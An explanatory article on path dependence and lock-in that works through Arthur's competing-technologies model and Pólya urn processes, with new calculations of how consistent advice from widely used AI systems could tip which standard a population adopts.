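# Increasing returns and path dependence: how small early nudges, including AI advice, can select lasting standards

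## Why early choices can decide which standard wins

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order or content of earlier events, and not only on the starting conditions and the merits of the options. Economists have studied path dependence since the early 1980s, largely to explain how a population settles on a standard, meaning the technology, practice or institutional design that most of its members share. The idea applies most strongly where there are increasing returns to adoption, which means that an option becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. A small early event, such as a few extra customers or one engineer's habit, can then determine which standard people use for decades. AI systems now advise many people at once, and the same recommendation given to many early adopters might be such an event.

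In a hypothetical region, small railway companies build lines one after another. Each chooses between a standard gauge and a broad gauge (the gauge is the distance between the rails), and trains built for one cannot run on the other. A company gains one unit of profit for every existing line its trains can run onto, and some engineers think the broad gauge is worth an extra one and a half units in itself. Of the first nine companies, five have built standard-gauge lines and four have built broad-gauge lines. If the tenth chooses the standard gauge, the count becomes six to four. An eleventh company whose engineers favour the broad gauge then compares six units for standard with five and a half for broad, and builds standard. If the tenth chooses the broad gauge instead, the count is five each, and the same eleventh company compares five units for standard with six and a half for broad, and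 builds broad. The gauges' own merits are the same in both cases, and only the adoption lead (the number of adopters of one option minus the number of adopters of the other) differs.

Real railways behaved much like this. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert traces the world's most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to the horse-drawn coal carts of a few mines near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge and kept it when he built the first modern railways. Engineers since then have usually favoured a broader gauge, but new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, and more than half of the world's routes now use Stephenson's.

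### Where increasing returns come from

Some technologies improve because people use them, which is called learning by using. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, whose designs improved quickly once they had built up experience in the air. Later adopters get the improved version, while a rival design that nobody flies doesn't improve in this way.

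A network effect is the gain a user gets from others using the same or a compatible option, such as the railway companies' profit from connecting lines. Arthur's own example is an island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule of the road. Drivers have no natural preference for either side, but as more of them keep left, keeping left becomes much safer than keeping right for the next driver.

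Production costs can have the same result even when users have no contact with each other. Arthur (1996) writes in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* that the first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later one cost $3. On those figures, the average copy costs about $53 if Microsoft sells a million and about $8 if it sells ten million. A competitor with the same development costs and a tenth of the sales would struggle to match Microsoft's price.

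Products and skills that develop around an option also make it more attractive. In the early 1980s, the growing number of IBM personal computers encouraged software firms such as Lotus to write programs for DOS, the machines' operating system, and those programs attracted more buyers. An airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on Airbus aircraft only has to update that training for the next Airbus, but would have to start again with a different make.

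The last source is information. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, describes a model by Robin Cowan in which every trial of a technology reduces uncertainty about its merits. A cautious adopter may reasonably prefer an option with a long record to an untried one that could be better. This can happen even if the leading option has not improved, because people know more about it. Since few people try the alternative, they continue to know little about it.

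In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000), following the economic historian Douglass North, extends this reasoning from machines to institutions. A new agency or legal code is expensive to set up, people learn to work within it, and it usually serves them better when others adapt to it too. Expectations add to the effect, because people who want to back the winner choose whatever they think others will choose, which helps it win. Pierson thinks the feedback is often stronger in politics than in markets, because competition does less to weed out bad arrangements, politicians have short horizons, and many institutions have rules designed to make change difficult.

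### Why some accidents wash out

Most of traditional economics assumes diminishing returns, meaning that an option becomes less attractive as it expands. A growing coffee plantation eventually has to use worse land, and hydroelectric power gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. Suppose that, by chance, the first several customers all choose hydropower over coal. They take the best sites, so the next dam costs more, and the next customer, if nearly indifferent, chooses coal. This shrinks hydropower's early lead. Over time, the two sources divide the market according to costs and preferences, and the order in which customers arrived has little effect.

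With increasing returns, an early run of luck makes the next customer more likely to follow, so the lead tends to grow. Arthur built a formal model to contrast this with diminishing returns. Under increasing returns in the model, the order in which customers arrive is enough to decide which of two technologies takes the whole market. Few industries have purely increasing or purely diminishing returns, though, and the balance can change. Arthur's example is the IBM PC, which began with strong increasing returns and later became close to a commodity.

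### Path dependence, lock-in and switching costs

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines a random process as path dependent if its own history changes the probabilities of where it ends up in the long run. This is stricter than saying that "history matters", which is true of everything. Market shares under diminishing returns are not path dependent, because they drift back to the same levels whatever happened early on. David insists that calling a process path dependent does not judge its result. Driving on the left, for example, is path dependent and harms nobody.

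Lock-in is a state in which adopters keep choosing one option because each of them would lose more than they gained by switching alone. On Arthur's island, a small payment to individual drivers for changing sides of the road would probably achieve nothing, since anyone who accepted it would drive into oncoming traffic. David describes lock-in as a region that a system can enter by its own motion but can leave only through some outside force. One such force was microwave transmission, which arrived in the 1950s, undermined the regulation of American telephones and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T. Arthur expects a lock-in to last only as long as its wave of technology, though he adds that a newcomer often has to be two or three times better in price, speed or convenience to displace the incumbent.

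A switching cost is what an adopter must spend or lose to move from one option to another. For a railway, it includes relaying the track and replacing the wheels. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish switching costs, which tie a buyer to their own earlier purchases, from network effects, which tie a buyer to what other people chose. A switching cost would exist even if there were no other buyers. A railway that could convert its track for free would still hesitate if its neighbours kept their existing track. Cheap conversion therefore does not by itself end a lock-in, because many adopters may also have to switch together.

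### When is a lasting choice a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis sorted path dependence into three degrees, and much of the later debate has been about these degrees. They differ in how good the chosen path was and what anyone knew about the alternatives.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the choice, but only with hindsight. Suppose railway companies settle on a narrow gauge while trains are light, and forty years later heavy traffic shows that a broad gauge would have been better. Relaying the track is expensive, but no one had the information that would have justified choosing differently. In third-degree path dependence, the choice was bad and could have been avoided at the time. Suppose most of the engineers wanted the broad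 gauge from the start, but each wrongly thought the others did not, so they all followed the existing lines when one short meeting would have revealed their shared preference. The term also covers a population that doesn't switch today even though it would gain after accounting for all the expense and effort of switching.

Only this last case is a remediable error, because a remedy requires a feasible alternative that somebody knew about or could have known about. A lasting choice that does no harm needs no remedy. When the regret comes purely from hindsight, nobody could have chosen better with what they knew at the time, and switching now won't help if it would cost more than it returned.

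Liebowitz and Margolis think a market very rarely stays with a worse standard when a better one is known and available. They argue that someone who knows of the better standard can make money by buying into it cheaply, subsidising the first users and charging later ones. They doubt that the QWERTY keyboard, the VHS videocassette or any other case has been shown to be a real example.

Their critics' replies vary in strength. David complains that the scheme comes close to ruling out the problem by definition, because if everybody would gain after all costs, including the cost of getting organised, rational people would already have moved. His complaint seems right about a lock-in that persists today, but less so about the moment of choice, when the engineers could have held their meeting. His better point is that the early choice may itself have made escape expensive. Calling a standard efficient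 because it is now too expensive to replace ignores this possibility. Puffert observes that the cases that interest historians mostly involve new products, where foresight is poor, and that the losing firms and workers care about the result even if society as a whole loses nothing. Pierson notes that the profit motive does little for institutions, since nobody can patent a constitution, subsidise its first users and collect the gains later.

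An early push can select a standard in all three degrees of path dependence, but whether the choice was a remediable error depends on what people knew, or could have found out, at the time.

### Nudges, errors and advice

A nudge can be one-off, such as a gift that brings one option fifty extra early adopters, or persistent, meaning a small push in the same direction on every adopter for as long as it lasts. Advice from a widely used AI system would normally be persistent, and some arithmetic shows why the difference is large.

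Let the advice share, φ, be the fraction of adopters who take the recommended option because an adviser recommended it, whatever they would otherwise have chosen. Suppose φ is 5 per cent, everyone else is equally likely to choose A or B, and, for now, nobody cares what others have picked. Among 1,000 adopters, 50 follow the advice. Among the other 950, one option typically leads by about 31 (the square root of 950) through chance alone. If every adviser recommends A, the advice adds 50 to A's lead, which is more than the typical chance lead. Among 10,000 adopters, the advice adds 500, compared with a typical chance lead of about 97, while the one-off gift still adds only 50.

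If the 50 followers consult 50 separate advisers, each as likely to favour A as B, the advisers' independent errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical net push of about 7 towards A or B. With common advice, meaning the same recommendation given to many adopters, all 50 push the same way. A common adviser can therefore make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still move the total further, because its mistakes all point in one direction.

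Increasing returns change these calculations, mostly by making timing matter more. A brief push may be enough to create a self-reinforcing lead if it comes early. Pierson makes the same point about subsidies, which are more likely to change the final outcome early in a process than late. Shared advice could also help. The engineers who each misjudged what the others wanted had no coordinator, and an adviser they all consulted could have steered them to the broad gauge.

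AI advice can influence people without selecting a lasting standard. For it to select one, five conditions must hold at once.

1. The options are close in merit. If one is plainly better for almost everyone, people will mostly find their way to it, and advice in its favour decides nothing.
2. There are increasing returns to adoption. Without them the advice moves the people who follow it and leaves the next adopter's choice as it was.
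3. The advice is consistent. It has to favour the same option across users and phrasings and, where people consult different AI systems, across those systems as well.
4. Adopters follow it, and enough of them would otherwise have chosen something else. A recommendation that only confirms what people had already decided adds nothing to the lead.
5. The result outlasts the advice. If the adviser falls silent or changes its recommendation and new adopters drift back to their old pattern, the advice had influence for a time but selected no standard.

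## Arthur's model of competing technologies

The tenth railway company in the hypothetical region tipped the eleventh, but one example can't show how often a small event decides a whole contest, or how small the event can be. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of such contests. Four leading journals rejected it over six years, according to *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's page about his work. The *Economic Journal* eventually published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations of the article.

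### When all adopters are alike

In the simplest version, every adopter has the same tastes. The table gives the payoff to the next adopter of each technology, using the 1989 figures as Puffert reprints them.

| Previous adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
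| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter would get 10 units from A and 4 from B, so they pick A. B still has no users, so the next adopter would get slightly more than 10 from A and still only 4 from B, and also picks A. By the time A has 90 adopters, its advantage over an unused B has grown from 6 units to 15. But at the same number of adopters, B's payoff would have matched A's at 30 and exceeded it after that. If payoffs stay level within each block of ten adopters, the first hundred adopters get a total of 1,450 units from A and would have got 1,750 from B.

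Chance plays no part in this example, so A would win every time, and anyone with the table could predict it. The example therefore shows that a population can settle on the worse option, but not that small events matter. An early push would change the result only if it led roughly the first twenty adopters to choose B, because B's payoff would then be 10, the same as that of an unused A.

Liebowitz and Margolis object that the bad result depends on people knowing very little. Suppose early adopters also gain when others join later, as the owners of a video recorder do. Anyone who knows the table and expects more than thirty adopters should then choose B, provided they trust the others to do the same. If everyone expects the others to choose A, choosing A is also sensible. If instead each payoff depends only on earlier adopters, waiting always brings a higher payoff, and nobody would want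 to go first.

Arthur rules out waiting. Each adopter must choose a new machine when the old one wears out, at a fixed time, and later improvements do nothing for a machine already bought. Even a perfectly informed first adopter would therefore choose A's payoff of 10 over B's 4, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. A stronger objection is that an owner could subsidise the first users and charge later ones. The owner of B could match A's payoffs by paying the first ten adopters 6 units each and the next ten 3 units each, or 90 units in all. Over a hundred adopters, B would then yield 300 units more in total than A could. Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns either technology, and without that assumption the example might well end differently.

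### Two kinds of adopter and a random walk

Chance plays a role when adopters have different preferences. In the main version of the model, half are R-adopters, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-adopters, who naturally prefer B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-adopter | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The terms a and b are the natural appeal of A and B to each type, with a_R larger than b_R and b_S larger than a_S. The terms r and s are what each previous adopter adds to the payoff, and both are positive under increasing returns.

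Adopters arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be an R or an S. Arthur imagines an observer who knows every payoff but not the order of arrival. The theory's "small events" are whatever determines this order, such as which factory's old engine fails first.

At first everyone follows their own taste. An R-adopter raises A's adoption lead by one and an S-adopter lowers it by one, so the lead follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. This continues until one technology is so far ahead that its popularity outweighs the tastes of those who prefer the other.

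An S-adopter abandons B when A pays more:

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B

Collecting the adopters on one side gives

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

The same steps for an R-adopter, who abandons A when B pays more, give

n_A − n_B < −(a_R − b_R)/r

Each barrier therefore equals the strength of a type's preference divided by the value each previous adopter adds. If S-adopters prefer B by five units and each previous adopter adds 0.1, they switch to A once it leads by more than 50 adopters. From then on both types choose A, so its lead grows with every arrival. With an unlimited supply of adopters, the walk is certain to reach one of the barriers, and one technology's market share then approaches 100 per cent.

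A's chance of winning follows from the fact that the average lead in fair coin tosses, taken over many repetitions, stays at its starting value. A wins if its lead reaches the upper barrier at U and loses if it reaches the lower barrier at −L. If A wins with probability P, the average final lead is P·U − (1 − P)·L. Setting this equal to the starting lead, zero, gives P = L/(U + L). With barriers at +50 and −50, A has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If R-adopters were twice as attached to A, the lower barrier would move to −100 and A would win two times in three.

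A fair random walk from zero takes L × U adoptions on average to reach a barrier, or 2,500 for barriers at ±50. Real markets may run out of adopters first. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model with 10,000 adopters, tastes worth 0.6 units and a gain of 0.01 per previous adopter. With those settings, the barriers are at ±60 and reaching one takes about 3,600 adoptions on average. Most runs locked in. When they halved the gain, the barriers moved to ±120 and the average rose to about 14,400 adoptions, more than the 10,000 in the simulation, and lock-in often did not occur.

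### What increasing returns take away

The same payoffs describe constant returns if r and s are zero, and diminishing returns if they are negative. Arthur compares the three cases by whether the market has each of four properties. *Dynamic Modeling of Competing Technology Designs, Pricing and Consumer Dynamics* (Fellman, Groothuis and colleagues, 2007) restates three of them from his later book, and the 1983 working paper defines the fourth, flexibility.

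A market is predictable if an observer can forecast the technologies' market shares with an error that shrinks to zero as adoptions increase. It is flexible if a small tax or subsidy on one technology, at any stage, can still change some later choices. It is ergodic if different orders of arrival lead, with probability one, to the same shares. It is path-efficient if, at every point, the less popular technology would not have given higher returns than the popular one if it had been developed to the same extent.

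| | Predictable | Flexible | Ergodic | Path-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing returns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing returns | No | No | No | Not necessarily |

Under constant returns, each person's choice doesn't depend on what others have chosen. After 10,000 adoptions, one technology typically leads by about 100, a split of 50.5 to 49.5 percent, and the shares keep approaching one half. A small subsidy changes no one's choice because it is worth less than anyone's preference for one technology over the other. Under diminishing returns, barriers limit the lead. When A gets too far ahead, even R-adopters find it crowded and choose B. A small subsidy moves a barrier slightly, and because the lead keeps reaching that barrier, some later choices change.

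Under increasing returns, an observer can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one. Changing the order of only the first few hundred adopters can change which technology wins. The market loses flexibility as the gap in payoffs widens, so a subsidy large enough to change adopters' choices today will be too small later. Arthur describes the difficulty for a government that wants to keep both road and rail healthy. A small subsidy to whichever has fallen behind will not revive it, and a large one may drive out the other.

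Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar tried to break lock-ins in their simulations. Once A held two thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters, they made B's natural appeal ten times greater and A's ten times smaller, but no lock-in broke until they made another tenfold change. Removing the network effect for S-adopters worked better, since they could then return to B regardless of what everyone else was using.

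Path efficiency clearly fails in the table of identical adopters, where people would have done better with B. In the two-type model, whether it fails depends on the type of adopter. If A wins, R-adopters have what they wanted, while S-adopters would have preferred an equally developed B. Arthur offers the car engine as a possible historical case. Petrol seems to have gained its edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and makers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. A 1970 NASA study found that a steam system for cars could weigh about the same as the conventional one and cost no more in fuel. This is weak evidence that steam would have been the better choice, because it is an engineering estimate for an engine nobody mass-produced.

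### Three ways to nudge the contest

Arthur built the model to explain the effects of accidents, but it can also be used to measure the effects of deliberate pushes. Unless a source is named, the figures in the rest of this section are new calculations with the model. They assume that an adopter's taste for one technology over the other is worth five units and that each previous adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. To keep the numbers round, they count a technology as the winner once it leads by 50 adopters.

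The smallest one-off nudge gives A a head start of one adopter. A then starts 51 steps above the lower barrier instead of 50, and because the barriers are 100 steps apart, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 per cent.

A payoff bonus permanently makes A worth half a unit more to everyone. S-adopters now switch to A when it leads by 45, and R-adopters switch to B only when it leads by 55. A's chance of winning rises to 55 per cent. The nudge is persistent but weak. Half a unit cannot outweigh a taste worth five, so the bonus changes no choices until the lead comes close to a barrier.

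Advice can change choices at any point. Suppose the advice share is 2 per cent, every adviser recommends A, and people stop listening once the lead has reached a barrier. Of every hundred adopters, two take A because of the advice and the other 98 split evenly. The lead therefore goes up with probability p = 0.51 and down with probability q = 0.49. For barriers at +N and −N, a standard result known as the gambler's-ruin formula gives the chance that A wins from a level start:

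P = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^N)

With N = 50, (0.49/0.51)^50 is about 0.135, and A's chance is about 88 per cent.

| Nudge towards A | Barriers at ±10 | Barriers at ±50 | Barriers at ±100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start of one adopter | 55% | 51% | 50.5% |
| Payoff bonus of half a unit | 75% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Advice share of 2 per cent | 60% | 88% | 98% |

As the barriers move apart, the head start and the bonus matter less, while advice matters more. The head start and the bonus become small relative to the distance the lead must cover to reach a barrier, and the contest lasts longer, so advice can influence more adopters.

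If the contest ends when either technology leads by 50 adopters, it lasts about 1,900 adoptions on average with advice. Two per cent of those adopters, about 38 people, follow the advice, but half of them would have picked A anyway, so the advice changes only about 19 choices. Each changed choice adds one to A's lead instead of subtracting one, a difference of two, so together they increase the lead by 38. Chance adds nothing on average, so A's average final lead is 38. Since every contest ends at +50 or −50, A must win about 88% of the time to produce that average. Without the advice, A would need a head start of 38 adopters to win as often.

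Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, consider a population with unequal numbers of R- and S-adopters, which is mathematically the same as this advice. They find that the imbalance makes the walk drift but has no major influence on the model. That is fair as a claim about whether the market locks in, but even a split of 51 to 49 has a very large influence on which technology wins.

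### Opposite errors and late advice

All this assumes the advice always favours A. If half the followers hear A recommended and half hear B, one adopter in a hundred takes A on advice, one takes B, and A's chance returns to 50 per cent. Independent advisers' errors therefore cancel here too. If three recommendations in four favour A, the net push towards A is 1 per cent of adopters and A's chance is about 73 per cent.

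Suppose instead that a common adviser has no good reason to prefer either option, so it picks one by something like a coin toss and recommends it to everyone. A's chance of winning is still 50 per cent before the toss, but either 88 or 12 per cent after it. The toss largely decides a contest that would otherwise have depended on the tastes and timing of a couple of thousand people.

Advice can also arrive late. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix to a paper on simulation models, gives the formula for a contest that starts at any lead x, with barriers at n_S above and n_R below:

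P = (1 − (q/p)^(x − n_R)) / (1 − (q/p)^(n_S − n_R))

If A is 25 adopters behind, it wins a fair contest 25 per cent of the time. With an advice share of 2 per cent from then on, it wins about 64 per cent of the time. If A is 40 behind, the same advice share raises its chance of winning from 10 to about 34 per cent.

Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset, because under increasing returns events matter only at certain times. In the two-type model, though, a moderate delay makes little difference. Advice adds about 38 percentage points from a level start and about 39 from 25 behind, and its effect fades only as the other technology nears its barrier.

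### How much depends on the assumptions

The 88 per cent comes from a deliberately simple model, and some of its simplifications make advice look more influential. One is that followers ignore their own payoffs. When the technologies have equal numbers of adopters, an S-adopter who takes A on advice gives up five units. If the same 2 per cent followed advice only when it meant giving up half a unit or less, the advice would change no choices until A led by 45 adopters, and A's chance would be barely above 50 per cent. But real followers may not know how much they are giving up, which is often why they asked for advice.

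The effect of advice also depends heavily on fixed tastes. In the two-type model, everyone has a strong preference, so a small lead changes nobody's mind, and the lead fluctuates long enough for the advice to add up. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel consider it more realistic that most people lean only slightly one way, and they replace the two types with a bell-shaped spread of tastes.

The result changes if tastes are spread evenly, from five units in favour of B to five in favour of A. The barriers stay at ±50, but when A leads by ten, everyone who preferred B by less than one unit now chooses A, so the next adopter picks A with probability 0.6. Any lead tends to grow from the start. The average contest takes about 150 adoptions instead of 2,500, and an advice share of 2 per cent raises A's chance only to about 58 per cent, no more than a head start of one adopter would. Getting back to 88 per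 cent would take an advice share of about 11 per cent, and if A started 25 behind, a share of 2 per cent would make almost no difference. Persistent advice therefore has a great advantage over a one-off head start only if the contest stays open for a long time.

The assumption that people ignore advice beyond the barriers matters less. If 2 per cent of adopters kept choosing A after B had locked in, B's lead would still grow by 96 for every hundred new adopters. Advice alone could reverse the lock-in only if more than half of new adopters followed it, whereas 2 per cent was enough to make A the strong favourite before either technology had locked in.

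Returns in the model also grow without limit. Arthur notes that both technologies can share the market if the payoffs from learning level off. Suppose the gain stops once a technology has 40 adopters. Popularity is then worth at most four units, which is less than a taste worth five, so nobody switches. Even with a ceiling at 100 adopters, one technology would have to be ahead by roughly 100 to 50 to lock in the market, and the typical lead after 150 adoptions is about 12. Without lock-in, a 2 per cent advice share leaves A with 51 per cent of the market for as long as the advice lasts. Returns must also continue after lock-in. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel switched them off in their simulations and concluded that a lock-in cannot last without something further to stabilise it.

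Adopters must also notice the lead. A lead of 60 is easy to see among 200 adopters but very hard to see among 10,000. In Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar's simulations, lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten when adopters followed their own tastes unless the gap in market share was at least 5 per cent. Lock-in also became rare when adopters would give up their preferred technology only for a gain of 5 per cent or more. An advice share of 2 per cent produces a steady gap of two percentage points, which adopters with a 5 per cent threshold for noticing would never see. An advice share above 5 per cent would eventually push the gap past that threshold, and the market could still lock in.

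Ownership matters in this version too, because an owner can cut its technology's price to counter the advice. In the two-type model, restoring even odds against an advice share of 2 per cent would require B's owner to cut the price by about 3.3 units for everybody, two thirds of what the adopters' tastes are worth. That may be too expensive, and the owner might do better to try to influence the adviser.

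An adopter who foresees that B would be better for everyone has a reason to hold out for it, but Arthur finds that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in more likely. If payoffs depend on who joins later, someone who expects a popular adviser to keep recommending A has a reason to choose A now, even without asking for advice.

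## Pólya urns and the timing of a nudge

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a lead changes nobody's choice until it reaches a barrier. But often even a small lead makes the next adopter slightly more likely to choose the leading option. The Pólya urn, a thought experiment the mathematician George Pólya introduced to model processes such as the spread of disease, describes this gradual reinforcement. It can also be used to calculate exactly how much more an early event can matter than a late one.

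The urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with a new ball of the same kind, and repeats this many times. Each draw stands for one adopter, whose chance of choosing A equals A's current share of the balls.

The first draw is A or B with equal probability. If it is A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, and the chance of drawing A rises to two thirds. Two A draws therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two B draws also have probability 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After three draws, A can have one, two, three or four of the five balls, and each of these outcomes has probability 1/4. The pattern continues, so after 100 draws A is as likely to have gained 3 balls as 50 or 97.

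A's share eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with a balls for A and b for B, the final share x follows a Beta distribution, with density proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1) (Pemantle 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). With one ball of each kind, the density is flat, so every final share is equally likely, and in half of all such markets one option ends with more than three quarters of the market. With 50 balls of each kind, the outcome is much more predictable, and A's final share falls between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20.

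The urn also shows why the adoption record of a single market can't establish whether A reached 80 per cent because early luck snowballed or because 80 per cent of people preferred A all along. The probability of a sequence depends on how many adopters chose each option, not on the order in which they chose. The sequence A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and B, A, A has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. Because of this property, called exchangeability, the urn produces the same sequences with the same probabilities as a process without reinforcement, in which a number between 0 and 1 is first drawn at random and every adopter then independently chooses A with that probability. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs several markets that started alike, or an outside push with effects that can be traced.

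### One extra ball, early or late

Suppose a supporter of A adds one extra A ball to the urn. In this urn, A's expected final share always equals its current share. At the start, when the urn holds one ball of each kind, the extra ball raises A's expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. When the urn already holds 51 balls of each kind, the extra ball raises it only to about 0.505, and raising it to 2/3 would take 51 extra balls.

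The chance that A ends up with the majority changes in a similar way. One extra ball raises it from 50 to 75 per cent at the start, but only to about 54 per cent at 51 against 51. The effect depends on the size of the urn, and the date matters only because the urn grows. In a market that opens with thousands of users on each side, a nudge of the same size has little effect even on the first day.

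### Adoption functions

Real adopters rarely choose in exact proportion to past shares. In *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) supposed that the next adopter picks A with probability f(x) when A's share is x, where f can be any continuous function. They proved that the share always settles at a point where f(x) = x.

Suppose 60 of 100 adopters have chosen A, and f(0.6) = 0.7, so the next adopter chooses A with probability 0.7. A's expected share then becomes 60.7/101, or about 60.1 per cent. It rises because 0.7 is higher than A's current share of 0.6. The share can settle only where the probability of choosing A equals A's current share. With 10,000 adopters, the same gap would move the share only about a hundredth as much, which is why the share moves more early on than later.

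On a graph of f(x) against x, the possible resting points are where the curve meets the diagonal. A's share tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal and fall where it is below. A crossing is stable if the curve goes from above the diagonal to below it as x increases, because the share tends to return after a small disturbance in either direction. A crossing from below to above is unstable, because any small disturbance tends to grow.

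Hill and colleagues showed that if f never reaches 0 or 1, the share has a positive chance of settling at a crossing where the slope of f is less than 1 and no chance of settling at one where it is greater than 1. Pemantle sketches why the share cannot settle at an unstable crossing. Random draws keep moving the share away from the crossing, and some of these moves are large enough for the drift to carry it further. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) applied such results to chemical reactions, the location of industry and competing technologies. When there are several stable points, early random fluctuations select one.

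In the original Pólya urn, the curve is the diagonal, so the share isn't pushed towards or away from any value. Reinforcement is weaker if half of adopters toss a coin and half copy a randomly chosen earlier adopter, so that f(x) = 1/4 + x/2. Each A user still makes the next one more likely, but the curve crosses the diagonal only at one half, and A's share always converges to that value. An early lead in share roughly halves each time the number of adopters quadruples.

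### Why strong reinforcement produces a near-monopoly

When reinforcement is stronger than proportional, the leader's share of new adopters exceeds its current share. In one version, each newcomer consults three random earlier adopters and copies the majority, which gives f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. In another, newcomers choose each option with probability proportional to the square of its share, which gives f(x) = x²/(x² + (1−x)²).

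| A's present share | Proportional rule | Majority of three | Squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Both curves cross the diagonal at 0, one half and 1. The middle crossing is unstable, so A's share tends to 0 or 1.

Under the squared rule, the losing option eventually stops gaining adopters. Pemantle describes a proof by Herman Rubin that represents the two options as independent alarm clocks, with each ring standing for a new adopter. After a clock has rung k times, its average wait for the next ring is 1/k². The average waits 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... add up to about 1.6, so each clock would ring infinitely often within a finite time. When the first clock reaches that point, the other has rung only a finite number of times. Under the proportional rule, the average waits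 are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which add up to infinity, so both options keep gaining adopters forever.

Some dissent turns the monopoly into a near-monopoly. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, analyses the majority-of-three rule when each adopter follows the sampled majority with probability p and otherwise chooses the other option. Up to p = 5/6, the market always returns to an even split, so an early lead can last only if adopters copy fairly reliably. At p = 0.9, one option ends with about 85 per cent of the market.

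### Adding advice to the urn

These works do not include an adviser, so the results with advice below are new calculations. If a share φ of adopters follows advice to choose A and the rest follow the original rule, the adoption function becomes φ + (1−φ)f(x).

In the plain urn, the adoption function is φ + (1−φ)x, a straight line that lies above the diagonal until they meet at x = 1. A's share therefore tends to 100 per cent for any φ above zero, but very slowly when φ is small. Franchini's result for straight-line adoption functions implies that B's expected share shrinks in proportion to n^(−φ), where n is the number of adopters. If φ is 2 per cent, halving B's share takes 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as many adopters. The table gives A's expected share when the urn starts with one ball of each kind.

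| Advice share | After 100 adoptions | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | 56% | 61% |
| 5% | 58% | 63% | 74% |
| 10% | 66% | 73% | 86% |

One extra ball at the start raises A's expected share to 67 per cent, which is more than an advice share of 2 per cent achieves over a million adoptions. But delay weakens the advice much less than it weakens the extra ball. If the advice begins when the urn holds 51 balls of each kind, A's expected share after another million adoptions is still about 58 per cent.

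Timing matters more when the advice is temporary. Advice that covers only the first 100 adoptions raises A's expected share to about 54 per cent, and the expected share stays there after the advice ends. The same campaign started at 51 against 51 raises it to less than 51 per cent.

Under the squared rule, the resting points solve

φ + (1−φ)·x²/(x² + (1−x)²) = x

One solution is always x = 1, where everyone chooses A. Multiplying out and dividing by (x − 1) leaves

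2x² − (1+φ)x + φ = 0

and therefore

x = [1 + φ ± √(1 − 6φ + φ²)]/4

The larger solution is an unstable threshold. Apart from random fluctuations, A's share must stay above it to keep growing. The smaller solution is the share A keeps if B locks in.

| Advice share | A's share if B locks in | Threshold for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 11% | 44% |
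| 15% | 20% | 37.5% |

An advice share of 2 per cent moves the threshold by only one percentage point, and B can still lock in. The effect of this shift depends on how many people have already adopted. The next table gives A's approximate chance of taking the market from an even split, with either one extra adopter or a 2 per cent advice share from then on.

| Starting adopters | One extra adopter | Advice share of 2 per cent |
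|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 88% | 52% |
| 51 each | 57% | 64% |
| 500 each | 52% | 87% |

In the smallest market, chance in the first few draws affects the outcome far more than the advice does. With 1,000 existing adopters, chance typically moves the share by only about one percentage point before reinforcement takes over, so a one-point change in the threshold has a large effect. The advice has the most influence when two options have large and nearly equal followings. But strong reinforcement makes such balance unusual, because a market that starts with almost no adopters will normally have tipped toward one option long before it reaches 1,000.

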